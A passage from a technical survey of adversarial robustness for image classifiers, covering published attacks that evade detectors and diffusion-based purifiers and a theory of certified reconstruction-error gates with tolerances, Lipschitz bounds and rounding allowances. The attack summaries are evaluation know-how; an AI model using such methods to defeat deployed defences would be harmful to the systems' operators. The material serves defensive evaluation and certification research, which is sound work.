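Reconstruction error is one of many signals researchers have tried for spotting attacked images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, written earlier in the same year as the MagNet attack, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they examined, which came from seven publications. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

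One of the ten detectors trains the classifier to recognise attacked images as an additional class. It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST by an attacker unaware of it. An attacker who knew its parameters succeeded every time, and the mean Euclidean change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another detector is a separate network. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one function with an eleventh class for "attacked" and ran an ordinary attack on that function. They stress that the choice of attack objective matters, because the obvious choice often makes a detector look far stronger than it is.

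*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains one reason attacks on detectors can fail. These attacks usually minimise a weighted sum of two penalties, one for the classifier and one for the detector. The sum can shrink because the detector penalty keeps falling while the classifier is still right about the image, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. Their attack instead works only on the classifier when the classifier is right, and only on the detector when the classifier is wrong. In a second version, each step also avoids directions that would undo progress on the other condition.

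The attack was tested on four detectors that nobody had broken before. It succeeds when the classifier returns the attacker's chosen class and the detector accepts the image. An infinity-norm limit caps the change to each value in the image. The false rejection rate is the share of ordinary images that the detector rejects.

| Detector | Success in the designers' tests | Change 0.01, 5% false rejections | Change 0.031, 5% false rejections | Change 0.031, 50% false rejections |
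|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, planted weaknesses that attract attacks | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis, internal activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency, a second transformed classifier | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis, relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

Most of these attacks get through even if a detector rejects half of all ordinary images. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the final stage of the steganalysis detector with a small neural network, so that result applies more to the signal the detector uses than to the exact published system.

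None of these four defenses measures reconstruction error, but a reconstruction-error gate that passes the original image x to the classifier is an easier target than they are. To lower the reconstruction error, an attacker only has to move x towards its reconstruction, and needs no gradient through the search for that reconstruction. The search slowed the attacks on Defense-GAN because it lies between x and the classifier, but here the classifier receives x directly.

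### Purification with diffusion models

In purification, a defence uses a diffusion model as its reformer, adding noise to the incoming image and then removing it. Most purification defences have no gate, so they depend entirely on the purified image being harmless.

Early evaluations were weak because exact gradients took too much memory. To compute one, the attacker has to store the results of every denoising step, which can run to hundreds of passes through a large network. Designers therefore tested with BPDA, or with the adjoint method, which recomputes the steps by solving an equation numerically and accumulates errors. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a shorter substitute process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so ordinary gradients fit in memory.

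They combined those gradients with two standard techniques. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's error, pulling the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range of change. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random runs of the defence, here 20. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255 per value. AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks.

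| Defence | BPDA | AutoAttack | Direct gradients (best attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | not reported | 24.1% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.2% | not reported | 0.0% |

The attack left DiffPure with 74.4% accuracy when it used the adjoint method and 46.8% when only the way of computing the gradient was changed, a difference of 28 points. The gap is much smaller for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, where DiffPure kept 79.5% against PGD and 81.7% against AutoAttack. DiffPure's 46.8% is close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 for a classifier with adversarial training and no purifier, although the attacks were different. In another test, putting a defence called SODEF in front of a classifier lowered its score from 53.7% to 49.3%.

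Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaging and gradients computed through the whole defence, or through the shorter substitute if memory runs out. Later work mostly agrees with their diagnosis. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and computes exact gradients one segment of the process at a time. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarial training does better under PGD with averaging and purification does better under AutoAttack, so a comparison using only one attack favours one of the defences. In its ImageNet test with changes of up to 4/255, Lee and Kim's improved purifier gave 70.7% accuracy on clean images and 42.2% on attacked ones.

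Good evaluations still take a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purifier with only nine diffusion steps, starting from 64 images that it had classified correctly. After 100 attack steps, the purifier still classified nine of them (14.1%) correctly. This took two days on two large graphics cards, and an earlier attempt with a trained stand-in for the purifier had used about 2,000 hours of computing. The 14.1% is hard to interpret because the purifier is random and sometimes misclassifies an image even without an attack.

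Evaluation practice in 2026 is uneven. *NADD* follows Lee and Kim's protocol with 20 random runs and criticises GDMP's evaluation for hiding the diffusion model's gradients, which a white-box attacker has no reason to ignore. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate purifiers' robustness and that PGD with averaging is more effective, but still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, for comparisons with adversarial training.

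*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA in particular is a poor test here. Blurring and image compression barely change an image, so treating their output as identical to their input is a good approximation. Diffusion purifiers considerably change even clean images, so the approximated gradient no longer matches them. The paper also found that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths an attacker's change into some consistent direction.

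The October 2026 paper *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* puts a gate in front of a diffusion purifier, for systems that tell real recordings from synthetic speech. Its adaptive test uses BPDA with averaging because gradients through the denoising process are impractical to compute. BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy on images by 35 points, so the test is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker with direct gradients.

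### Which attacks a latent-space certificate excludes

A latent-space certificate rules out attacks that use images in the range of G with codes inside its certified region. If f assigns class A to G(z) for every z in that region, no code there can produce the images that Athalye and colleagues found. If the gate doesn't check that the code is in the region, an attacker can pick one just outside it.

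Such a proof may be hard to get. Athalye and colleagues found a misclassified generated image near every digit they tried, at an average distance of about 2.1. A verifier cannot certify a region that contains such an image, so either the regions would have to be small enough to exclude these images or the classifier would have to be more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried retraining for robustness on faces, but it did not remove all such errors.

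An inaccurate search does no harm as long as it ends inside the region, because every code there gives the same class. An attacker then gains nothing by averaging over noise, and the defender no longer needs the search to be unpredictable.

Attackers can still exploit the tolerance. If the classifier receives x', the certificate does not constrain its answer. If it receives the reconstruction, the attacker has to change which reconstruction the search returns. Suppose the gate also has the generator for class B, whose range runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The search reconstructs the input (1.2, 0.45) as (1.2, 0), and the system returns A. Moving the input up by 0.1 changes the reconstruction to (1.2, 1), and the system returns B. Both reconstruction errors are 0.45, which is within the tolerance, and both certificates are correct.

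## When acceptance proves that the certificate applies

To rule out attacks that exploit the gate's tolerance, a verifier has to prove the classifier's answer for every input the gate can accept, not only for generated ones.

### A certificate with a tolerance

Let r be the residual x − G(z), the part of an input that the generator fails to reproduce. The verifier has to prove this premise:

For every code z in the certified region Z and every r with ||r|| ≤ τ, f(G(z) + r) = y.

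The gate may accept an input x only after checking, for a specific code z, that z lies in Z and that ||x − G(z)|| ≤ τ. Then f(x) = y for every accepted input x.

To prove this, take any accepted x and the code z that the gate used, and let r = x − G(z). The gate has checked that z is in Z and that ||r|| ≤ τ, so the premise gives f(G(z) + r) = y. Since G(z) + r = x, it follows that f(x) = y.

Like the bound on the true distance, the proof does not depend on how the gate obtained z. It also does not assume that x is a natural image or that whoever made it was honest. A white-box attacker who chooses x and z together gets either the label y or a rejection. Attacks on the tolerance fail because the premise includes r, and attacks on the range fail because the gate checks that z is in Z. Attacks on the search can only cause rejections.

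The gate still has to use the certificate's generator and norm, and f has to receive exactly the x that the gate measured. The system therefore cannot resize or compress the image after the gate accepts it.

If a system has several certified regions with different labels, no input can pass the gate for two labels, because f(x) would have to equal both. Two generated images from regions with different labels must therefore be more than 2τ apart, since otherwise their midpoint would lie within τ of both.

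The premise also has to hold for every code, not just most. If a verifier proves that a detector is right on 83.5% of a segment, an attacker can pick an input whose code lies in the rest. Mirman and colleagues point out that probabilistic properties of this kind do not carry over from one network to the next as naturally as deterministic ones. But if the right class scores highest throughout a piece of the segment, that piece has its own deterministic certificate, so a gate could accept only codes from such pieces.

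### Two ways to prove the premise

A verifier can treat the residual as an additional input to the joined network, which then maps z and r to f(G(z) + r). For the face decoders described earlier, this adds 12,288 inputs to at most 64 latent ones. In the infinity norm, the allowed residuals form a box, with every value between −τ and τ, and most verifiers accept boxes directly. In the Euclidean norm, they form a ball of radius τ, which the verifier can enclose in the same box. But the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 111 times for these faces, so a proof over the box may fail where a proof over the ball would succeed.

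The additional inputs also remove the advantage of certifying a segment, because a segment thickened by τ in every direction is no longer a segment. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* points out that, for a network of fixed depth, starting from a segment reduces the worst-case complexity of an exact proof from exponential to polynomial in the number of neurons per layer. ApproxLine could easily enlarge its boxes by τ, but it would also have to replace its exact segments with boxes, which would make it less precise.

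The alternative keeps the latent-space proof as it is and extends it with a bound on how fast the classifier can change. Let M(x) be the margin of class y at x, which is negative if another class scores higher. Suppose the verifier proves M(G(z)) ≥ m > 0 for every z in Z, and L is a Lipschitz constant of M in the norm of the tolerance. Then

M(G(z) + r) ≥ M(G(z)) − L·||r|| ≥ m − L·τ,

which is positive whenever

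τ < m/L.

The premise then holds. An ordinary certificate establishes only that the margin is positive, so the verifier must also return a lower bound m on the margin. This is easy for an exact chain of segments, because the margin along each segment is smallest at one of its two ends, so the verifier only has to check the segments' endpoints.

L only has to hold within τ of the certified images, so it can be much smaller than a constant for the whole input space. It must bound how fast the margin changes, not the individual scores. If the score vector changes by at most ℓ per unit of Euclidean distance, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·ℓ per unit, so L = √2·ℓ is safe.

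The margin condition takes little compute to check but is conservative, because it assumes that the smallest margin and the steepest slope occur at the same place and that the residual points in the worst direction. A verifier that receives r as an input can account for the classifier's actual behaviour near each generated image, and may prove a larger tolerance.

### The example repaired

In the two-dimensional example, M(x) = x1 − 4·x2 for class A. At the generated input (z, 0) the margin is z, so over the codes from 1 to 3 the smallest margin is m = 1. The margin changes fastest in the direction (1, −4), at a rate of L = √(1 + 16) = √17, or about 4.12 per unit of Euclidean distance. The condition is therefore

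τ < 1/√17 ≈ 0.2425.

The gate used a tolerance of 0.5, about twice what the certificate supports. With τ = 0.24, it rejects the input (1.2, 0.4) but still accepts (1.2, 0.2), which has a margin of 0.4 and belongs to class A.

The condition cannot be loosened in this example. The point (0.941, 0.235) lies on the boundary between the classes, 0.2425 from the generated input (1, 0), so any larger tolerance would admit inputs of class B.

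The limit also depends on the norm. In the infinity norm, both coordinates can move by the full amount at once, so the margin can change by 1 + 4 = 5 per unit and the limit becomes 0.2.

A single tolerance rejects some safe inputs. For example, f assigns the input (2, 0.4) to class A with a margin of 0.4, but the gate rejects it because its error of 0.4 exceeds the tolerance of 0.2425. That tolerance comes from the code z = 1, where the margin is smallest. If the verifier splits the region, it can certify m = 1 for codes from 1 to 2 and m = 2 for codes from 2 to 3. The gate can then use a tolerance of up to 0.485 for the second half and accept (2, 0.4) with the code 2.

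### When the classifier receives the reconstruction

If a system classifies the reconstruction, the ordinary certificate guarantees the same label throughout each certified region, but a small change to the input can move the search to a region with a different label.

Ilyas and colleagues limit how far the reconstruction can move. Let the gate accept two inputs x and x' that are at most ε apart, with codes z and z' and a tolerance of η. By the triangle inequality,

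||G(z) − G(z')|| ≤ ||G(z) − x|| + ||x − x'|| + ||x' − G(z')|| ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε.

So if f gives the same label to every pair of generated images within 2η + ε of each other, the system gives the same answer to x and x'. As with the gate that passes on x, this holds for any codes the search returns, even if an attacker controls the search, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call their attack overpowered.

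The condition explains how moving the input (1.2, 0.45) up by 0.1 could switch the system's answer. The ranges for class A and class B are 1 apart. With the gate's tolerance of 0.5, the reconstructions of two accepted inputs 0.1 apart can be up to 2·0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 apart, so one can lie in each range. With a tolerance of 0.4, they can be at most 0.9 apart, so the answer cannot switch. At this tolerance, the gate rejects both (1.2, 0.45) and (1.2, 0.55), because each is at least 0.45 from either range.

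Ilyas and colleagues test whether the condition holds for a real classifier, but they don't prove it. They write the worst case as the largest disagreement between the classifier's outputs over all pairs of codes within the distance limit. A small maximum would bound the damage. They estimate it with 10,000 rounds of gradient steps on pairs of codes, which finds some pairs that disagree but may miss worse ones. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum, while a guarantee needs an upper bound.

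Their distance limit for faces leaves a tolerance of only 0.78 in the Euclidean norm, or an average error of 0.007 per value, even if the attacker changes nothing. They enforced the limit through a penalty and counted pairs somewhat beyond it as valid, so some of the disagreements they found may not violate the condition.

A verifier could check this by taking two copies of the joined network and proving that, for every pair of codes, either the images are more than 2η + ε apart or the labels agree. This doubles the number of latent inputs but doesn't add a residual with one entry per pixel.

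Ilyas and colleagues also apply the triangle inequality to a classifier that receives x itself, but the argument fails there. They reason that if a real image and a slightly altered copy receive very different outputs, then some pair of generated images within 2η + 2ε of each other must too, so training the classifier to agree on nearby generated images would protect real ones. But the triangle inequality limits distances between images and does not restrict f outside the range. In the two-dimensional example with codes from 1 to 3, f assigns class A to every generated input, so no pair disagrees, but it assigns (1.2, 0) to A and (1.2, 0.4) to B. The evidence for their retrained digit classifier is therefore its measured accuracy under attack.

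### Why the gate has to reject part of the range

For most generators, no amount of training can make the 2η + ε condition hold for all codes. The codes usually form a connected set, such as a box or the whole latent space, and the generator is continuous. Suppose f assigns class A to G(z0) and class B to G(z1). The label must change somewhere on the straight line from z0 to z1, so that line contains arbitrarily close codes whose images receive different labels. Because G is continuous, those images are also arbitrarily close. So for any positive value of 2η + ε, some pair of images within that distance has different labels.

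The gate can satisfy the condition only by rejecting codes near where the label changes, even when the input is a generated image with zero reconstruction error. The codes it accepts must form separate regions, one or more per class, and images from regions with different labels must be more than 2η + ε apart.

Suppose the generator G(z) = (z, 0) accepts all codes, so that f changes from B to A at z = 0. With a tolerance of 0.1 and input changes of up to 0.1, the codes permitted for the two classes must be more than 0.3 apart. The gate could accept codes of at least 0.16 for class A and at most −0.16 for class B. It would then reject (0.05, 0), which the generator can produce exactly, because the nearest permitted image is 0.11 away.

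The verifier can prove that the regions are far enough apart by using the sets it has already computed to enclose the generator's outputs, since the distance between two enclosing sets is never larger than the distance between the outputs inside them. This proof does not involve the classifier's margin or Lipschitz constant. If the system classifies the reconstruction, the generator's outputs for different classes have to be far apart, whereas if it classifies x, the classifier has to change slowly.

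A gate that passes on x also has to reject part of the range. Its regions for different labels are more than 2τ apart, and the margin m shrinks towards zero near a change of label, so no positive tolerance τ satisfies τ < m/L there.

The results of Ilyas and colleagues fit this argument. The pairs they found tended to combine features of both classes, such as faint facial hair, as one would expect near a decision boundary. Retraining reduced the average divergence between the two outputs of a pair from 2.47 to 0.08, but the classifier still gave some pairs different labels. It had mostly become less confident near the boundary. A continuous classifier can give nearly equal probabilities on both sides of a boundary, but its label still has to change somewhere.

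How serious this drawback is depends on how many real inputs fall between the classes. Rejecting a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be sensible anyway, but a generator can also place ordinary images near the boundary.

### Why not simply compute f(x)?

An obvious objection to the gate that passes x to the classifier is that the theorem concludes f(x) = y, which running the classifier once would show. The gate needs a proof beforehand and perhaps thousands of generator passes per input to predict a value that the system is about to compute.

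The objection is right for a single label. The gate transfers this claim completely, but the claim's only practical use is to check the installation. If the gate accepts x and the classifier returns anything other than y, then the proof, the software or the copy of one of the networks is wrong.

If the gate accepts x with an error of e, the certificate also covers every input within τ − e of x, because each one lies within τ of the same generated image and so receives the same label. A conventional verifier would have to run separately for each x to prove this, whereas the gate relies on one proof made in advance.

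But if the tolerance came from the condition τ < m/L, even this claim can be established with less computation and without the generator. Running f on x gives the margin M(x), and no input closer to x than M(x)/L has a different label. This direct radius is always larger than the gate's, because M(x) ≥ m − L·e, so M(x)/L ≥ m/L − e > τ − e. For the input (1.2, 0.1) and a tolerance of 0.24, the gate guarantees a radius of 0.14 and the direct calculation gives 0.19. The gate can give a larger radius only if the verifier took r as an input and proved a tolerance larger than m/L.

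So a gate is useful only for claims that we cannot settle by running f on x, namely claims about larger variations of x that the system has not seen and about whether the answer is true.

### Variations that have not happened yet

Suppose a verifier has certified, with a tolerance, that a detector returns "bald" for every view of a turning head, and the gate accepts a frontal photograph of that head. What can we conclude about the same head in profile?

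The certificate covers G(z') + r for every code z' on the segment and every residual r up to τ, so it covers a later photograph that lies within τ of a generated view on the segment. Accepting the first photograph shows that f returns "bald" for any generated view on the segment with that photograph's residual added. It does not show that a later photograph is covered, because a real profile has its own residual, which may exceed τ if the generator reproduces profiles less accurately than frontal views.

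The classifier gives the same answer for every photograph that the gate accepts and whose code lies in this region. Running the classifier on one photograph does not guarantee this for the others. For the segments of Mirman and colleagues, the residual can be measured at both ends, which are the encodings of a photograph and its mirror image, but there is no photograph to compare with the views in between.

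One could remove the condition by bounding the generator's error in advance. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that partly does this. It puts real altered images within β of generated ones with high probability, and limits the size of the codes involved to a constant α. Their certificate covers codes up to size δ, with no residual. If it covered codes up to size α and residuals up to β, real altered images would fall inside the certified set with high probability.

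*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* also omits the residual. Its procedure first computes the code z of the image x as if the generator could be inverted exactly, a step the paper describes as straightforward. The segment it certifies therefore starts at G(z) rather than at x.

Published certificates that include such a term seem scarce. The closest match is *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022), which certifies classifiers against image transformations such as zoom blur and pixelation and does not invert a generator. It uses a smoothed classifier, which averages the original classifier's output over many randomly transformed copies of an image. The average changes slowly as the transformation becomes more severe, so one can calculate a radius R, measured in severity, within which the answer stays the same.

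Because these transformations have no convenient formula, Hao and colleagues train a neural network to imitate them, and derive the radius for the imitation. They then prove that if the imitated image is always within a Euclidean distance ε of the truly transformed one, for a small enough ε, the radius for the real transformation is larger than

R·(1 − A·ε).

The constant A depends on how steeply the imitating network's layers change, not on the classifier. If A·ε is 0.1, the radius for the real transformation shrinks by at most 10%. After this correction, the method certified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images against zoom blur and 25.0% against defocus blur, while none of the methods it was compared with could certify any.

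Here ε serves the same purpose as τ, but it has to hold for every severity in advance, whereas a gate measures the residual of each input as it arrives. One can run a blur program as often as needed and compare its output with the imitation, which helps, but an ε measured on sample images would still only estimate the true maximum. The smoothing adds a further chance of error, because in practice one estimates the average from a limited number of random copies.

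A related term appears in *TSS* (2020), an earlier certificate for transformations. When software rotates an image, most pixels land between grid positions, so their values have to be interpolated. *TSS* notes that a certificate has to bound the resulting errors, and that doing so is hard both analytically and computationally.

### Whether the answer is true

A certificate can prove that f returns "bald" even when the person has hair. To prove that the answer is correct, the verifier needs the true answer for each input, which a generator can supply if its latent code describes the state of the world.

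Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, did this for a network that estimates a camera's position from a picture of a road. The state consists of two numbers, the camera's sideways offset from the centreline, up to 40 units or roughly two metres either way, and its viewing angle, up to 60 degrees either way. In place of a trained generator, they use an exact calculation that produces the 32 by 32 pixel image for any state. Their method, Tiler, works as follows:

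1. Divide the possible states into small tiles. Each tile gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the true offset.
2. For each tile, compute a box in pixel space that contains every image from that tile.
3. Use a verifier to find limits l' and u' for the network's output on the whole box.
4. The error for this tile is then at most the larger of u' − l and u − l'.

If a tile contains true offsets from 10 to 11 and the network's output lies between 9.5 and 11.8, the error is at most 1.8.

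For a new image, Tiler finds all the boxes that contain it and takes the largest of their error bounds. This gate needs no search, because checking whether an image is in a box takes only two comparisons per pixel. The method is practical because there are only two state variables. Ten intervals for each of 64 latent numbers would produce 10^64 tiles.

In Tiler, the claim about the network's output covers more images than the claim about its correctness. The output limits l' and u' hold for any image in the box, including one that an attacker has made. The error bound holds only for images that the camera could have taken from one of the states under consideration, and Yang and Rinard's proof of it makes no allowance for real cameras that differ from the calculation.

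The gate needs only one code near x to prove what f returns, but to prove that the answer is correct, it needs a bound that covers every state that could have produced x. Tiler therefore takes the largest bound among all the matching boxes.

This kind of proof can include a tolerance. Suppose the verifier proves that, for every state s and every residual r of size at most τ, the network's output on G(s) + r is within E of the correct output for s. If a real image x has true state s and lies within τ of G(s), then the network's error on x is at most E. The gate cannot check that x lies within τ of G(s), because the true state is unknown. It can only check that x lies near G(s′) for some state s′.

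In the two-dimensional example, suppose the code z is the true state and a network estimates it by reading off x1. If an input lies within 0.24 of the point generated by its true state, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.24. Now suppose an attacker moves the input (1.2, 0), whose true state is 1.2, to (1.5, 0). The reconstruction error is zero, so the gate accepts the input, but the estimate is wrong by 0.3. The proof is still valid, but its bound doesn't apply because the input is 0.3 from the point generated by its true state. The gate can't detect this from the reconstruction error.

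For correctness, then, a gate can only provide evidence against the assumption. If no state produces an image within τ of x, the assumption is false for x and the error bound does not apply. Acceptance means only that the gate has not shown the assumption to be false. The assumption has to be justified in some other way, such as by a physical limit on how much the camera's image can differ from the calculated one, or by a limit on what an attacker can change.

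### Rounding error

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed gate computes the distance with rounding error. Let ρ be a bound on the total error, including the error in the computed G(z). The gate should accept x only if the computed distance is at most τ − ρ, which ensures that the exact distance is at most τ.

The classifier's scores need an allowance too. If rounding can change the computed margin by up to μ, the condition becomes

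τ < (m − μ)/L,

which ensures that the computed scores also put class y first.

These allowances can be small, but they can't be assumed negligible. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the 12,288 squared differences for a small colour image one after another can produce a relative error of 7 × 10⁻⁴ in the sum in the worst case. Computing the distance in double precision removes most of this error. The error in G(z) is harder to bound because each layer can amplify errors from the previous one. One option is to evaluate G at the chosen code with interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards.

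Rounding the tolerance up can make the gate accept an input of the wrong class. In the two-dimensional example, 1/√17 is 0.242536 to six places. If a designer rounds it up to 0.2426, the gate accepts the input (0.94117, 0.23535), which lies 0.24259 from (1, 0) and belongs to class B.

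## How much reconstruction error a sound gate can allow

A sound gate needs a tolerance small enough for a verifier to prove the classifier's answer for every input within it. To be useful, the gate must also have a tolerance large enough to admit ordinary inputs. In published measurements on digits and photographs, these two requirements still seem to conflict.

### The ceiling between two classes

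Suppose a gate has a certified region for class A and another for class B, both with tolerance τ. Let D be the smallest distance between a generated image from one region and a generated image from the other. By the midpoint argument given earlier, D must be more than 2τ, so

τ < D/2.

A better classifier or verifier cannot raise this limit. If a gate uses separate tolerances for the two classes, the same argument gives τ_A + τ_B < D, so a class whose images the generator reproduces badly could have the larger tolerance.

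In the two-dimensional example, the ranges for class A and class B are 1 apart, so the ceiling is 0.5. The classifier f has a limit of about 0.2425 for each class, less than half the ceiling. For class B, the generated point closest to the boundary is (3, 1). A classifier that assigned A to everything below x2 = 0.5 and B to everything above would support any tolerance under 0.5. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest certified region always reaches the ceiling.

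### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, one can estimate D from distances between real images. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020) reports that the median squared Euclidean distance from an image to the closest image with a different label is 40.97, or a distance of 6.4. If a generator reproduced both images in such a pair exactly and the gate had to accept both, τ would have to be below 3.2.

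This estimate is rough because real generators do not reproduce images exactly, and the ceiling depends on the distance between the reconstructions. Projecting onto a flat range could only bring the two images closer together, but projecting onto a curved range can also push them apart. The 6.4 figure is also a median, so half of all digits have a neighbour of another class closer than that, and a single tolerance must be small enough for the closest pair in the certified regions.

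Dathathri and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for this figure. A scale from 0 to 1 is most likely, since they test digit classifiers against changes of 0.1 and 0.3 per pixel, the usual limits on that scale. It also fits Tramèr's (2021) remark in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. If the scale ran from −1 to 1, all distances would halve when converted to a 0 to 1 scale, and the ceiling would be only 1.6.

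Hashemi and colleagues gave Defense-GAN's detector a threshold of 0.0536. If this is a mean per pixel, the detector's tolerance is 6.5 for pixels between 0 and 1. That would be twice the ceiling and almost exactly the median distance to the nearest digit of another class, so a gate with this tolerance could accept a typical digit as a match for a generated digit of the wrong class.

Lowering the tolerance to 3.2 requires a threshold of 0.013. That is below the average error of Hashemi and colleagues' attacked digits, 0.0157, so the stricter gate would have stopped many of those attacks, at least until the attackers adapted. It would also reject some ordinary digits. The number depends on how their errors are distributed, but the published threshold gives only the largest error.

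### What actual classifiers support

The ceiling assumes the best possible classifier, and trained classifiers fall short of it. Tramèr tested a digit classifier trained on attacked images, which classified 72% of digits correctly under attacks of Euclidean size up to 2.1 and none under attacks up to 4.45. A certificate cannot cover an image if an attack within the certified radius succeeds, so no certificate for this classifier could cover more than 72% of digits at radius 2.1.

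*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a proved Lipschitz bound of 140.6 for an ordinary digit classifier with 96.5% accuracy, and 9.8 for a network trained to keep the bound low, which had 97.1% accuracy. Assuming that these bounds are for the whole score vector in the Euclidean norm, the margin can change up to √2 times as fast as the bound. If the smallest margin over a certified region were 10, the condition τ < m/L would limit the tolerance to about 0.05 for the ordinary network and 0.72 for the constrained one. For a tolerance of 3.2, the constrained network would need a margin above 44 at every code in the region.

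Networks designed to control their Lipschitz constant give better bounds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs, which give a certificate in one forward pass. The simplest bound on a network's constant is the product of its layers' constants, which can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers return every input unchanged and have constant 1.

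Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste, because they preserve the length of every vector and so have constant 1 in every direction. Training them takes a lot of computation, since an ordinary gradient step leaves the matrix no longer orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. It instead moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, and approximates the computationally heavy part of the step with a few matrix multiplications. Its ImageNet networks have one to two billion parameters and improve the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way within the radius.

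For the infinity norm, Dathathri and colleagues certified 87.8% of digits at 0.1 and 43.4% at 0.3, using networks trained on attacked images. A tolerance of 0.1 in this norm is hard to meet. If the generator draws the edge of a stroke one pixel out of place, a pixel there can change from nearly black to nearly white, and the gate has to reject the digit.

### Photographs

Photographs have far more values than images of digits, so small errors in each value add up to larger distances. The best inversions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 described earlier had a root-mean-square error of about 0.039 per value. The table converts that error to a distance for each image size used in published robustness results. These distances are what a generator with the same accuracy per value would produce, not errors measured on those datasets.

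| Images | Values per image | Radii that classifiers reach (Euclidean) | Reconstruction error at 0.039 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 30% correct under attacks up to 1.45, 10% up to 2.0 | about 2.2 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | certified results at 1 | about 15 |

The CIFAR-10 accuracies come from a strong 2021 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison. They are upper limits on what a proof about that classifier could achieve. On ImageNet, reducing the error to a distance of 1 would require a root-mean-square error of 0.0026, about two thirds of one brightness level.

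Some autoencoders do reach such accuracy, including the plain one of Yamaç and colleagues. But it reconstructed damaged photographs just as well, which suggests that its range includes nearly everything near a photograph. That does not harm a certificate, but the verifier must then cover a region with enough dimensions to describe all this detail. Most of the benefit of starting with a short latent code would be lost.

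For photographs, the limit probably comes from the classifier's sensitivity rather than the ceiling, since two photographs of different things usually differ by far more than 30 in Euclidean distance. More robust classifiers would therefore allow a larger tolerance. On digits, even a perfect classifier could not support a tolerance of 6.5.

### Proofs that include the generator

A more accurate generator is usually larger, which gives the verifier more to process. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how generator size affects verification of classifiers of celebrity faces. For each of 100 pairs of images, they tried to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same along the latent segment that represents a turning head. They used decoders of three sizes, each with 32 latent dimensions, and a verifier with an 800-second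 limit. The table's activation counts include the units of both the decoder and the classifier.

| Image size | Decoder | Activations | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | Small | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| 64 × 64 | Deeper | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| 64 × 64 | ResNet-18 | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| 128 × 128 | Small | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| 128 × 128 | Deeper | 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 |
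| 128 × 128 | ResNet-18 | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 |

The ResNet-18 decoder produced the most realistic faces, but the verifier proved nothing about it. Verification tools have improved since, according to the 2026 competition results, but the competition's benchmarks use small generators. None of these proofs includes a residual, which would add 49,152 inputs for the larger faces.

Even the best decoder may leave large errors. Hanspal and Lomuscio report an error of 0.051 per pixel for it on the smaller face images, on a scale from −1 to 1, and label it a root-mean-square error. If that label is right, the Euclidean distance would be 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a decoder with 32 latent numbers would then be more accurate per value than the best inversions of Stable Diffusion v1.5, so the figure may be a mean squared error, which would make the distance 12.5.

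Dathathri and colleagues verified the reconstruction error of a digit decoder with about 10,000 activations. For a given digit, they took a box of codes around its encoding and tried to show that every code in the box decodes to an image within 6.4 of the digit. Their method bounds each ReLU with quadratic constraints, which are tighter than linear ones. For half of the digits, the proof succeeded for boxes about 50 times as wide as simple interval bounds could handle. Each proof took up to seven hours on one graphics card. Such a proof bounds the error over the whole box before any other image arrives, but 6.4 is twice the error that a sound gate for digits could allow.

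### Moving the region inside the classifier

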